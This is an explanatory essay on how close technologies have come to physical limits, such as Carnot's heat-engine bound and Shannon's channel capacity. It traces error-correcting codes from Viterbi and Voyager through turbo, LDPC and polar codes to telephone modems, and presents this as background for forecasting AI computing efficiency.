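# How closely engineering approached physical limits in communications, engines and transport, and what that suggests for AI computing

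## Physical limits and how to measure the distance from them

Technologies differ widely in how close they have come to the best performance that physics allows. Error-correcting codes have come very close. They add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise, and information theory sets a minimum signal power below which no code can do this reliably. In *On the design of low-density parity-check codes* (2001), Chung, Forney and colleagues simulated a code that came within 0.04 decibels of that minimum, so it needed about 1 percent more power. Airliners stopped getting faster because of fuel costs, although physics allows higher speeds. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* (2009) gives cruising speeds of 480 to 510 knots for airliners of its day, compared with 525 for the Boeing 707, a common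 jet of the 1960s.

Computing for AI is still improving because chips perform more operations per joule and better algorithms need fewer operations for the same result. Neither trend can continue forever. Progress may end close to a theoretical bound, as it did for error-correcting codes, or at a point where going further is no longer economical, as it did for airliner speed. Forecasts of how cheap and capable AI will become depend a good deal on which of these happens. The older fields offer some evidence, but using it requires first distinguishing several meanings of "limit".

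### Physical limits, design limits and economic optima

A physical limit is a bound on performance that follows from physics or mathematics and holds for every design. White lamps, for example, have a maximum efficiency that depends on the eye, which responds strongly to green and hardly at all to the far ends of the spectrum, so energy emitted at those ends produces little visible brightness. Murphy (2013), in *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light*, calculated that a lamp that wasted nothing as heat would give between 250 and 370 lumens per watt. The range comes mainly from how much of the dim edge of the spectrum one may leave out and still call the light white, so even this limit depends on how the task is defined.

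A design limit is the best that one kind of device can do, and another kind may surpass it. An electric resistance heater reaches its design limit by turning each joule of electricity into one joule of heat. A heat pump instead uses electricity to move heat in from outdoors. For a house at 68 °F (20 °C) and outside air at 35 °F (about 2 °C), Goshen College's *Comparing Heat pumps* finds that an ideal heat pump would deliver 16 joules of heat per joule of electricity. The resistance heater is therefore a factor of 16 short of the physical limit.

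The economic optimum is the point at which one more step of improvement costs as much as it is worth to the buyer. For example, the heat that leaks through loft insulation is inversely proportional to its thickness. Going from 10 to 20 centimetres halves the loss, the next 10 centimetres save a further sixth of the original loss, and the 10 after that save only a twelfth. Each layer costs about the same, so at some thickness another layer is no longer worth buying. If the price of gas doubles, that thickness increases, although the physics of heat conduction is the same.

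### What Carnot and Shannon found

Engineers improved steam engines for more than a century without knowing how much improvement was possible. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned about 0.5 percent of the heat of its coal into work, and James Watt's engine of 1776 turned about 2.5 percent, according to David Jordan's *Limit Thinking* (Asimov Press, 2025). The French engineer Sadi Carnot, who found the theoretical limit in 1824, remarked that people had "often" asked whether the improvement of steam engines had "an assignable limit", so Jordan slightly overstates the case when he writes that nobody had yet imagined one. Before Carnot, though, they had no answer, and no way of reaching one that did not depend on the details of a particular engine.

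Carnot's *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* argues that the most work any heat engine can get from a given quantity of heat depends only on the temperatures of the hot body that supplies the heat and the cold body that receives it. Carnot wanted principles for "all imaginable heat-engines", and he considered an ideal engine in which heat never flows from a warmer body to a cooler one without doing work. Such an engine can also run in reverse, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If another engine could get more work from the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine in reverse, return all the heat to the hot body, and still have work left over. Repeating the process would create work out of nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible, so no better engine can exist. He compared the heat to a waterfall, whose power depends on the height of the fall and the quantity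 of water, whatever wheel is used.

Carnot's one important mistake, shared by most physicists of his day, was to treat heat as an indestructible fluid that passes through an engine undiminished. An engine actually turns some of the heat into work. His principle still held once this was corrected, and *Reflections of Sadi Carnot* (2025) recounts how Rudolf Clausius later used it to define entropy and so to state the second law of thermodynamics.

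Carnot's limit was new because it applied to all heat engines, including ones nobody had thought of yet. Before Carnot, an inventor disappointed with steam could hope that another vapour would do better, and several people had built engines that ran on alcohol. Carnot could dismiss the alcohol engines' supposed advantage in power without testing one.

Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, did the same for communication in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Suppose that a channel carries 1,000 binary digits a second and that noise flips one in every hundred. Shannon calculated that 919 bits of information get through each second. This is fewer than the 990 digits that arrive correctly, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. The sender can reduce errors by repeating digits. Sending each digit three times and letting the receiver take a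 majority vote cuts errors to about 3 in 10,000 and the useful rate to 333 bits a second. Sending each digit five times cuts errors to about 1 in 100,000 and the rate to 200. With enough repetition to make errors almost disappear, the rate would approach zero. Shannon wrote that it is "by no means true" that near-perfect reliability requires this, though he granted that one would expect it to.

Some code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below the channel's capacity, here 919 bits a second, but no code can do this above capacity. Shannon proved that good codes exist below capacity by averaging the error rate over a huge collection of randomly chosen codes. The average is tiny, and at least one code in the collection must do at least as well as the average. The proof gives no practical way to find that code, and Shannon conceded that nobody had an explicit method for constructing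 one outside some trivial and special cases. Engineers knew the limit for decades before they had a practical way to approach it.

Both men showed that performance has a ceiling and that an ideal design could come as close to it as one likes. Many other bounds lack this second property. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, calls a bound loose when practice meets other obstacles long before reaching it. An engineer learns very little from the distance to a very loose bound. For example, Markov cites two calculations from basic physics under which Moore's law, the periodic doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could continue for another 150 or 600 years, while the industry's own roadmap at the time projected 10 to 20.

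A bound can also fail because one of its assumptions is wrong. Biochemists once believed they knew the maximum speed at which molecules could find each other by drifting through a liquid. In the early 1970s, according to Jordan's Asimov Press essay, they measured proteins finding their targets on DNA faster than that. The calculation had assumed a search through three dimensions, but the proteins were sliding along the strand. Similarly, Markov explains that by a textbook rule of optics, the 193-nanometre lasers that print circuits should not be able to produce details much smaller than 70 nanometres. Manufacturers still used them for the 45- and 22-nanometre generations of chips, by distorting the printing masks to compensate for the blurring. In both cases, people had mistaken a design limit for a physical one. Carnot's and Shannon's results have lasted because they depend on so few assumptions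 about the device.

### Stating the gap

The gap is the distance between practice and the physical limit, and Carnot was already measuring it for steam engines. In the closing pages of *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (Carnot and Kelvin, 1890, in English translation), he estimated that a kilogram of carbon could ideally raise 3,920 cubic metres of water by one metre. The best engines he knew of, which drained mines in Cornwall, raised 195, and an old engine at Chaillot raised 22. The gap was a factor of 20 for the Cornish engines and about 180 for the one at Chaillot.

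Carnot's estimate of the limit was rough, as he admitted, and too high. Lifting 3,920 cubic metres of water takes about 30 percent more energy than burning the carbon releases, so no engine could do it. Any error in the limit also makes the measured distance from it wrong. With the modern formula and the two temperatures Carnot assumed, 1,000 °C and 0 °C, the Cornish engines were a factor of about 12 from the limit.

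Communications engineers prefer to express ratios of power in decibels, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A factor of 10 is 10 dB and a factor of 2 is about 3 dB. Decibels add where ratios multiply, so two successive doublings of power make about 6 dB. *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) gives a starting point for the field. Without a code, a sender needs a ratio of energy per bit to noise of 9.6 dB to keep errors down to 1 bit in 100,000. The lowest ratio possible under Shannon's theory is −1.6 dB, so the gap is 11.2 dB, a factor of about 13.

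People measure very large gaps in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The Landauer limit is the minimum energy that erasing one bit of information must dissipate, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A hypothetical switch that dissipated 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per erased bit would be six orders of magnitude above that limit.

| Case | Ratio | Decibels | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
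| Code simulated by Chung and colleagues | 1.01 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| A lamp at half its physical limit | 2 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Cornish engines, by Carnot's own estimate | 20 | 13 | 1.3 |
| The imaginary switch | 1,000,000 | 60 | 6 |

The three units carry the same information, though they leave different impressions: "13 decibels" sounds milder than "a factor of 20".

### How the choice of measure changes the picture

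When measuring how close a technology is to its physical limit, the maximum it is compared with matters far more than the unit. As MIT News points out, an engine that turns 35 percent of its heat into work has little left to gain if the maximum is 50 percent, but a lot if it is 80 percent. Common measures of efficiency often leave out the true maximum.

Physics Today's *Efficient use of energy* (1975), which summarises a study by the American Physical Society, considers a furnace that transfers 60 percent of its fuel's energy to air blown into a house at 43 °C while it is freezing outside. This furnace delivers only 8.2 percent of the heat that the best possible device could supply with the same fuel, because that device would also pump in heat from outdoors. The usual efficiency figure is 60 percent because it compares the heat delivered with the energy in the fuel alone. The furnace is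 therefore a factor of about 12 from the physical limit, but less than a factor of 2 from the limit used in the usual figure. The physicists stressed that they measured against "a task maximum, not a device maximum", meaning a limit set by physics rather than by the furnace's design.

According to IEER's *The Second Law of Thermodynamics*, a typical gas furnace reaches 85 or 90 percent on the first measure but only a few percent on the second. Improving the furnace could not raise either figure much, but replacing it could deliver far more heat from the same gas. If a fuel cell turned 60 percent of the gas's energy into electricity, and that electricity drove the ideal heat pump described earlier, the system would deliver nearly 10 joules of heat for each joule of gas.

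Codes show the same effect. The 11.2 dB gap for uncoded transmission, a factor of 13, applies when the sender can use unlimited bandwidth. Costello and Forney put the gap at 7.8 dB, a factor of 6, when the sender must keep to the bandwidth it already has. The code that came within 0.04 dB of the limit is nearly perfect only in power. It works on blocks of ten million bits, which at 10,000 bits a second would take about 17 minutes to arrive, too long for a telephone conversation.

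### Why airliner speed is a different kind of case

Airliner speed has no nearby physical limit from which to measure a gap. Concorde carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. The speed of sound, about 570 knots at cruising height, is a threshold above which costs rise, not a physical limit. An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom, so many countries banned supersonic flight over their land.

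Fuel costs rise with speed below the threshold too. Drag grows roughly with the square of speed, according to a 2011 Slate article, so flying 10 percent faster means about 21 percent more drag. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor whom the MIT School of Engineering consulted, said that airliners have not sped up mainly because of fuel economy, and that modern engines work best at somewhat lower speeds than older ones did. The only firm physical limit on speed itself is the speed of light, about a million times faster than an airliner, but knowing the size of that gap would not help an airline or manufacturer.

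Engines can also stop improving at an economic optimum, but their efficiency can still be compared with a physical limit. Carnot described high-pressure steam engines that released their used steam into the air and so lost some of the work it could have done. They were cheaper, simpler and smaller than engines with a condenser, and English mines used them to pull coal wagons. Carnot approved, and wrote that saving fuel should often give way to safety, durability, space and the cost of installation. The owner of such an engine could still work out how much coal a perfect one would save. An airline has no corresponding figure for speed. An observer therefore cannot tell from a long plateau alone whether a field has reached a physical limit, exhausted one design or reached the point where buyers stopped paying for more.

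## How error-correcting codes reached the Shannon limit

Airlines have no formula for the best possible speed, but communications engineers have had one for the best possible data rate since 1948. Shannon's paper gave the capacity of a channel with the most common kind of noise, the steady hiss that heat produces in every receiver:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width in hertz of the signal's frequency band, S is the average power of the received signal, and N is the average power of the noise in the same band. The base-2 logarithm of a number is the exponent that 2 must be raised to in order to give that number, so log₂ 16 is 4. The formula assumes that the noise is equally strong at all frequencies in the band and that its values from moment to moment follow a bell curve.

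When signal and noise are equally strong, a band one megahertz wide can carry up to 1 million bits a second. Three times as much signal as noise allows 2 million, and 15 times as much allows 4 million, so each added unit of signal power increases the maximum speed by less than the one before.

### The least energy per bit

The designer of a spacecraft with a small transmitter wants to know how little energy each bit needs, and this follows from the same formula. Let N₀ be the noise power per hertz, so that N = N₀B. A sender that transmits R bits a second and spends energy E on each has signal power S = ER. Let r = R/B, the number of bits per second that each hertz of the band carries. At capacity R equals C, so dividing the formula by B gives

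r = log₂(1 + rE/N₀)

and solving for E/N₀ gives

E/N₀ = (2^r − 1)/r

No code can work reliably with less. Suppose a sender has to deliver 1 million bits a second and can choose the bandwidth.

| Width of band | r | Least S/N | Least E/N₀ | Least E/N₀ in decibels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MHz | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| 1 MHz | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 MHz | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.718 | −1.44 |
| Unlimited | near 0 | near 0 | 0.693 | −1.59 |

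In the 10 MHz band the noise is 14 times as strong as the signal, yet a good enough code can still deliver the message almost without errors. Widening the band further saves hardly any energy. For small r, 2^r is close to 1 + r ln 2, so E/N₀ approaches ln 2, or −1.59 dB, and never falls below it. For thermal noise, N₀ is Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, so the minimum energy per received bit equals the Landauer limit for erasing a bit at that temperature.

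A code's gap depends on whether one measures from this floor or from the limit at the code's own r. Most of the codes below use only two signal levels, one for 0 and one for 1. According to Costello and Forney, the loss from that restriction is less than 0.2 dB when r is below 1.

### Why Shannon's proof gave no usable decoder

A receiver can decode Shannon's random codes by comparing the incoming signal with every possible codeword and picking the closest. This is impractical for long messages, because a message of k bits has 2^k possible codewords. The Mariner spacecraft of 1969 sent 6 bits at a time, as blocks of 32 digits, so there were only 64 codewords to compare. For 100 bits there are about 10³⁰, and a machine that checked a billion a second would need 40 trillion years.

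Peter Elias of MIT showed in 1955 that low error rates close to capacity require long blocks. He also showed that almost all randomly chosen codes perform about as well as the best ones, so good codes were plentiful, but engineers lacked one they could decode. In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes*, Gallager (1963) imagined an engineer responding to Shannon's theorem with "Splendid" and then asking how to build the equipment for long blocks.

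Encoding turned out to be manageable because an encoder can use parity checks instead of storing a list of codewords. A parity check is a rule that a certain group of digits must contain an even number of 1s, and the encoder can satisfy many such rules by adding suitable digits to the message. Elias proved that codes of this kind can be as good as Shannon's random ones.

Most coding theorists of the 1960s looked for parity checks whose algebraic structure guaranteed the correction of a fixed number of wrong digits. The Swiss mathematician Marcel Golay had found a celebrated code that turns 12 bits into 23 digits and corrects any three errors. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, it saves only 2.3 of the 11.2 dB between uncoded transmission and the Shannon limit. The code is short, and its usual decoder starts by treating each received digit as a definite 0 or 1, which discards the difference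 between a clear digit and a doubtful one. *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (Gallager, 1962) gives an example in which this step alone reduces a channel's capacity from 0.5 to 0.37 bits per symbol.

### Viterbi decoding and Voyager

Elias also invented convolutional codes, which engineers found much easier to decode well. The encoder moves along the message and computes each output digit from the current bit and the few bits before it. If it stores six earlier bits, it has 64 possible states.

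In 1967 Andrew Viterbi published a way to decode convolutional codes. The decoder works along the received signal and, for each of the encoder's 64 states, keeps only the history ending there that best matches the signal so far. It can drop the others because histories that end in the same state have the same possible continuations, so a worse match can never become the better one. The decoder therefore follows 64 histories however long the message is, though each extra bit of memory in the encoder doubles that number.

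Viterbi had intended the algorithm for a mathematical proof. Jerry Heller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), saw that it was practical for codes with short memories, and that a 64-state code could save around 6 dB. If that saving holds at an error rate of 1 in 100,000, about 5 dB of the original 11.2 dB gap to the Shannon limit remained. The first decoder to use the algorithm from Linkabit, a company Viterbi co-founded, filled a rack and handled 2 million bits a second. By about 1975 Linkabit had put the algorithm on a chip.

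In between, coding theorists held a workshop in Florida in April 1971 that they remember for Ned Weldon's "coding is dead" talk. Weldon argued that they had cut themselves off from reality for too long. Irwin Jacobs, another of Linkabit's founders, held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding. Costello and Forney suggest that both men were right, since algebraic coding had reached diminishing returns. The field as a whole was still far from the Shannon limit.

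A Viterbi decoder's errors tend to come in bursts, so the engineers of the 1977 Voyager mission put an algebraic code around the convolutional one. Forney had introduced this arrangement, called concatenated codes, in 1966. The outer Reed–Solomon code works on groups of eight bits and can repair any 16 wrong groups in a block of 255, however many bits in each group are wrong, so bursts do less harm. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, the combination needs 7.3 dB less than uncoded transmission and is about 2.5 dB from the limit at its r.

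Further gains from this approach required much more computation. When the main antenna of the Galileo spacecraft failed to open, around 1992, engineers reprogrammed its computers with a convolutional code of 16,384 states, 256 times as many as Voyager's, and several Reed–Solomon codes of different strengths. These codes lowered the required E/N₀ to 0.8 dB at an error rate of 2 in 10 million, still 2.4 dB above the floor.

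### Turbo codes

The next advance came from Claude Berrou, a professor of circuit design in Brittany who was not a coding theorist. Berrou was studying how to put a decoder on a chip. A remark that certain decoders amplify the signal-to-noise ratio led Berrou to wonder whether feeding a decoder's output back in would amplify the ratio again. Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima (1993), in *Near Shannon Limit Error-Correcting Coding and Decoding*, named the resulting codes "turbo codes", after the turbo engine.

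A turbo encoder sends the message bits together with check bits from two small convolutional encoders, one of which takes the message bits in a scrambled order. The receiver has a simple decoder for each encoder. One decoder estimates the probability that each bit is a 1. The other refines those estimates using its own check bits and sends them back, and the exchange continues for many rounds. Each decoder passes on only the information its own check bits have added, because otherwise the same evidence would be counted repeatedly and the estimates would become too certain. The scrambling helps because a run of doubtful bits in one order is spread among clearer bits in the other.

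Berrou's team simulated a turbo code with two 16-state encoders and blocks of 65,536 bits. After 18 rounds of decoding, the error rate reached 1 in 100,000 at an E/N₀ of 0.7 dB. That is 0.7 dB above the Shannon limit of 0 dB for this code rate, and 0.5 dB above the slightly higher limit for signals with only two levels. Costello and Forney estimate that the turbo code needs an E/N₀ about 1.6 dB lower than Voyager's code does, with roughly the same decoding work. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better method, although both decoders needed cheap electronics to be practical.

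Many specialists did not believe the result, and some said the authors "must have made a 3 dB error". Divsalar and Pollara (1995), in *Turbo Codes for Deep-Space Communications*, confirmed it at JPL but noted that the original paper had left out details needed to reproduce it. At a much higher error rate, 5 in 1,000, their own turbo codes beat a convolutional code developed for Galileo by 0.25 to 0.7 dB, again with less decoding work.

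The original simulation of turbo codes covered about 8 million bits. At an error rate of 1 in 100,000, that gives about 80 errors, which is enough to estimate the rate, but the simulation was too short to measure much lower rates. Somewhat below 1 in 100,000, the error rate of turbo codes almost stops falling as the power rises, because some of their codewords differ in only a few digits. Engineers call this an error floor.

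### Iterative decoding on a code of 20 digits

In his 1960 doctoral thesis, Gallager had described a decoder that works by repeatedly exchanging odds. He designed it for low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, in which each check covers only a few digits and each digit belongs to only a few checks, however long the block. A small example in the thesis has 20 digits and 15 checks, with four digits in each check and every digit in three checks.

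| Check: its digits | Check: its digits | Check: its digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6: 1, 5, 9, 13 | 11: 1, 6, 12, 18 |
| 2: 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7: 2, 6, 10, 17 | 12: 2, 7, 11, 16 |
| 3: 9, 10, 11, 12 | 8: 3, 7, 14, 18 | 13: 3, 8, 13, 19 |
| 4: 13, 14, 15, 16 | 9: 4, 11, 15, 19 | 14: 4, 9, 14, 17 |
| 5: 17, 18, 19, 20 | 10: 8, 12, 16, 20 | 15: 5, 10, 15, 20 |

Suppose noise flips digits 1 and 2. A check fails when it contains an odd number of wrong digits, so check 1, which contains both, passes. Checks 6, 7, 11 and 12 fail. A simple decoder then flips every digit that belongs to at least two failed checks. This corrects digits 1 and 2, but it also flips digit 6, which was correct but belongs to checks 7 and 11.

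After this round only digit 6 is wrong, and checks 2, 7 and 11 fail. Digit 6 belongs to all three, and no other digit belongs to more than one of them. The decoder therefore flips digit 6 back, undoing its own earlier mistake. All 15 checks now pass, and the decoder has recovered the correct message without searching a list of codewords.

Gallager's better decoder keeps a probability for each digit instead of a firm 0 or 1. Suppose that digits 2, 3 and 4 each have a probability of 0.1 of being a 1. By check 1, digit 1 must be a 1 if an odd number of those three are 1s. The chance of that is

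½[1 − (1 − 2p₂)(1 − 2p₃)(1 − 2p₄)]

where p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the three probabilities. Here it comes to ½(1 − 0.8³), or 0.244. Suppose also that the other two checks on digit 1 give the same figure, and that the received signal for digit 1 itself pointed to a 1 with probability 0.6. The odds of a 1 are then (0.6/0.4) × (0.244/0.756)³, or about 0.05 to 1. A digit that looked slightly more like a 1 is now about 95 percent certain to be a 0.

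The decoder does this for every digit and then repeats the calculation with the new probabilities. As in a turbo decoder, the probability sent to each check leaves out the evidence that came from that check. The formula assumes that the digits are independent, which stops being true after a few rounds, when evidence returns through a loop of checks to where it started. Gallager expected the effect to be minor and kept iterating. The work per digit in each round is the same for any block length, so the total grows in proportion to the length instead of doubling with every bit.

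### Why Gallager's codes lay unused for thirty years

The early results were good. In one test, a computer decoded 1,000 blocks of 504 digits, half of them check digits, with 32 digits wrong in each. It corrected 974 blocks and failed to decode the other 26. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that an LDPC decoder rarely settles on a wrong codeword, because the codewords differ in so many digits. When decoding fails, the decoder usually doesn't settle on any codeword, so the receiver can detect the failure and request the block again.

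Gallager found that, with the type of noise Shannon's formula assumes, a code of this size reached an error rate of 1 in 1,000 at an E/N₀ of 2.4 dB. Uncoded transmission needs 6.8 dB to reach the same error rate. The limit at this r is 0 dB, so the code was already only 2.4 dB from the limit in 1963. Voyager's code was about as far from the limit fourteen years later, but at an error rate a hundred times lower.

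Computers of the time decoded Gallager's LDPC codes too slowly for practical use. An IBM 7090, a large scientific computer, took about a tenth of a second per round of decoding. Most blocks needed 9 to 19 rounds and carried 252 bits of message, so the machine could decode roughly 130 to 280 bits a second, while a telephone circuit carried 1,200 or 2,400 without any coding. Measuring an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000 took many hours of computing, so Gallager could not show how the codes behaved at the error rates most users wanted. Codex, a company founded in 1962 around codes by Gallager and James Massey, never seriously considered using LDPC codes.

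The high cost of computing explains well why coding theorists ignored LDPC codes in the 1960s and 1970s. Costello and Forney, who estimate that electronics became about a million times faster between 1971 and 2006, find it harder to explain why the neglect lasted until the mid-1990s. Michael Tanner had pointed out in 1981 that decoders for these codes suit integrated circuits, because many simple units can work in parallel, but the field largely forgot his paper too. The revival required cheap computing, but the surprise of turbo codes triggered it. The people who then rediscovered LDPC codes came mostly from physics and computer science. In *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes*, MacKay and Neal (1996) reported that LDPC codes came almost as close to the limit as turbo codes.

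### Thresholds and the last half decibel

Gallager's book had predicted that "further mathematical analysis will probably be fruitless". Analysis closed most of the remaining gap all the same, and it built on a calculation in Gallager's own paper. Take a very long code with six digits in each check and three checks on each digit, and a simplified decoder that flips a digit when two of its checks both fail. If the channel flips a fraction p₀ of the digits, and a fraction p is wrong after some round, the fraction wrong after the next round is

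p₀ − p₀[(1 + x)/2]² + (1 − p₀)[(1 − x)/2]², with x = (1 − 2p)⁵

The second term counts wrong digits that the decoder corrects, and the third counts correct digits that it spoils. If the channel flips 3 percent of the digits, the share of wrong ones falls towards zero over successive rounds, from 3 percent to 2.5, 1.8, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 percent. If the channel flips 5 percent, the share rises to 5.8 percent in the first round and decoding fails. The threshold is about 4 percent. Gallager calculated that the full decoder, which uses probabilities, could handle 7 percent. Shannon's limit for a code with this proportion of check digits is 11 percent.

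Around 2000, Thomas Richardson, Rüdiger Urbanke and others found a way to track the whole spread of probabilities from round to round, a method known as density evolution. Designers could then calculate a code's threshold on paper and adjust the code to improve that threshold. The most useful adjustment, which Michael Luby and colleagues had already found, was to include some digits in many more checks than others. The decoder becomes certain of those digits early and can then use them to determine the rest.

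Chung and colleagues used this method to design a code whose threshold is 0.0045 dB from the limit for two signal levels, which means it needs 0.1 percent more power than the limit. This threshold assumes an infinitely long block and unlimited decoding rounds, and some digits in the design belong to 8,000 checks. They instead simulated a simpler code, with at most 200 checks per digit, which came within 0.04 dB of the limit at an error rate of 1 in a million.

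Kudekar, Richardson and Urbanke (2010) explained why another construction also works so well. It links many copies of an LDPC code in a chain, so that neighbouring copies share checks. They showed that, on a channel that erases digits instead of flipping them, the chain raises the threshold of the fast iterative decoder to that of the best possible decoder for the original code.

### Polar codes and a proof

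Proving that a family of codes can reach capacity requires more than a good threshold for one design. In 2006, according to Costello and Forney, theorists had such a proof for LDPC codes only on channels that erase digits. Arıkan (2008), in *Channel polarization*, constructed codes that provably reach capacity on every memoryless two-input channel that treats 0 and 1 alike.

The idea is easiest to follow on a channel that erases half of all digits. To send two bits, u and v, the encoder transmits u + v (counting 1 + 1 as 0) and then v. The receiver decodes u first, which requires both transmitted digits, and both arrive a quarter of the time. Given u, either digit is enough to recover v, and at least one arrives three quarters of the time. Two equal channels, each with capacity ½, have become a worse one with capacity ¼ and a better one with capacity ¾. The total capacity is unchanged at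 1 bit, and *Polarization for arbitrary discrete memoryless channels* (2009) gives the same rule for every channel with two inputs.

Applying the step again to pairs of equal channels gives four channels with capacities of 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16. With more repetitions, nearly all the channels become either almost perfect or almost useless, and the share of almost perfect ones approaches the original capacity. The sender puts message bits on the good channels and fixed digits, known to the receiver, on the bad ones. For a block of N digits, encoding and decoding each take a number of steps proportional to N log N.

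The proof concerns blocks that grow without limit, so it doesn't give the gap to the Shannon limit in decibels for a code of a given size. The channels also separate slowly into perfect and useless ones as the block grows. With eight channels, only two are within 1 percent of either extreme, and a short polar code with this simple decoder loses capacity on the other six.

### From calculation to working equipment

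The table sets out the history of the gap, measured from the limit at each code's own r.

| Code | Gap (dB) | Errors per bit | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 1 in 100,000 | Calculation |
| Convolutional, 64 states, Viterbi decoder | about 4 | around 1 in 100,000 | Working equipment |
| Voyager, 1977 | 2.5 | 1 in 100,000 | Working equipment |
| Galileo, about 1992 | about 2 | 2 in 10 million | Working equipment |
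| Turbo, 1993 | 0.7 (0.5 for two signal levels) | 1 in 100,000 | Simulation |
| LDPC, 2001 | 0.04 for two signal levels | 1 in a million | Simulation |
| LDPC, 2001 | 0.0045 for two signal levels | as few as one likes | Threshold in theory |
| Polar, 2008 | tends to 0 | as few as one likes | Proof for endless blocks |

Equipment has stayed further from the limit than simulations have. In 2006 Costello and Forney wrote that practical systems routinely came within 1 dB of the limit, which means they used up to 26 percent more power than the minimum, and that turbo and LDPC codes were becoming standard for deep space. A receiver using the code with the 0.04 dB gap has to store each very long block whole and go through it many times. Designers of practical decoders were looking for LDPC codes of about a thousand digits with a regular structure, which are easier to build in silicon.

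Deep-space communication was the natural first use for the strongest codes. Almost all the noise comes from the receiver, so Shannon's formula describes the channel accurately. Bandwidth is plentiful, the ground station can be as complex as needed, and even a fraction of a decibel matters a great deal to a mission.

### The stricter limit for short messages

Shannon's limit assumes that the sender can use blocks of any length. In a long block, moments of strong and weak noise average out. A short one may simply meet a bad stretch, and no code can fully protect against that. In 2010 Yury Polyanskiy, Vincent Poor and Sergio Verdú worked out how much this costs. Their approximation for the best possible rate is

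R ≈ C − √(V/n) × q + log₂(n)/(2n)

R and C are in bits per transmitted symbol, and n is the number of symbols per block. V measures how much noise makes the information per symbol fluctuate. q depends on the share of blocks allowed to fail, and is 3.09 when that share is 1 in 1,000.

*Towards Massive, Ultra-Reliable, and Low-Latency Wireless Communication with Short Packets* (2015) gives an example in which the capacity is 1 bit per symbol at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. If 1 packet in 1,000 may fail, the shortest block in which any code can reach 70 percent of capacity is between 110 and 138 symbols long. By Shannon's formula, an infinitely long block could carry the same 0.7 bits per symbol at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.62. Even with the best code, the short packet therefore needs about 2 dB more signal power.

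Halving the penalty takes a block about four times as long. In the same example, the formula allows 88 percent of capacity with 1,000 symbols and 96 percent with 10,000. *Channel Coding Toward 6G* (2024) reports that some well-known codes already perform very close to this approximation when blocks are short. To save more than the small remaining difference, a designer has to accept longer packets or more failures.

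## How close modems, mobile networks and optical fibre come to capacity

A code that needs less signal power is worth as much as the equipment it replaces. To gain a decibel without a better code, a space mission needs a transmitter with 26 percent more power or a ground antenna with 26 percent more area, such as a dish 67 metres across instead of 60.

### What a decibel was worth in deep space

Massey (1992) reports in *Deep-Space Communications and Coding* that engineers in the mid-1960s valued each decibel on the link from a spacecraft to Earth at about $1 million. The code on the 1969 Mariner spacecraft saved 2.2 dB, so at that rate it was worth about $2.2 million.

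Most of this gain depended on how finely the receiver measured each incoming digit, which was cheap to improve. Rounding each digit to 0 or 1 before decoding would have lost about 2.0 dB, nearly the whole gain. A receiver that distinguishes eight signal levels instead of two loses only 0.1 dB. The two extra bits of measurement per digit therefore saved 1.9 dB, worth nearly $2 million at the prices of the time.

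Coding was cheap partly because the only complicated component, the decoder, stayed on the ground, and the spacecraft needed just a simple encoder. Building a decoder is also mostly design work, and engineers can copy a finished design, whereas every new antenna needs its own steel and foundations. After Linkabit put its decoder on a chip, each later generation of chips made the same calculations cheaper.

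Coding now greatly reduces the transmitter power needed. RF Essentials, a supplier's glossary, gives the example of a turbo code that saves 9.5 dB at an error rate of 1 in a million, which allows 89 percent less transmitter power or three times the range in free space. But the code needs twice the bandwidth, and the decoder adds delay and uses power. Deep-space missions could easily accept all three drawbacks, but most users on Earth have less bandwidth to spare. Massey concedes that even Codex, the early coding company, owed its commercial success mainly to a decision in the late 1960s to make fast modems for telephone lines.

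### Telephone modems and the voice line

A modem turns bits into sounds that a telephone line can carry. The line passes a band about 3,000 hertz wide, but with little noise. The signal is at least 28 dB (630 times) stronger than the noise, and on many lines 32 to 34 dB stronger. Prandoni (2004), in *Information Theory in Modem Practice*, used Shannon's formula to estimate the capacity in bits per second:

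| Signal-to-noise ratio | 2,400 Hz | 2,800 Hz | 3,200 Hz | 3,429 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 dB | 22,200 | 25,900 | 29,600 | 31,700 |
| 30 dB | 23,800 | 27,700 | 31,700 | 33,900 |
| 32 dB | 25,300 | 29,600 | 33,800 | 36,200 |

Early V.21 modems sent 300 bits a second, about 1 percent of capacity, by switching between two tones. Later modems varied the strength and timing of a single tone, so that each symbol could take one of many states. Modems built to the 1984 V.22bis standard sent 600 symbols a second, each with 16 possible states. A symbol therefore carried 4 bits, for a total of 2,400 bits a second.

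3am Systems' *Dial-up modem technology primer* explains how the successor standard, V.32, reached 9,600 bits a second with the same 16 states. Older modems split the band in two, one half for each direction. A V.32 modem subtracts the echo of its own transmission from the signal it receives, so both ends can use the whole band at once, and each sends 2,400 symbols a second.

Adding states brings them closer together, so noise makes the receiver mistake one for another more often. Trellis-coded modulation, an option in V.32, nevertheless doubles the number of states to 32 and uses the extra bit for a convolutional code, which prevents more errors than the closer spacing causes. By the early 1990s modems had reached 14,400 bits a second. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (1994), then set the top speed of the V.34 standard at 28,800, and ITU (1996) later raised it to 33,600.

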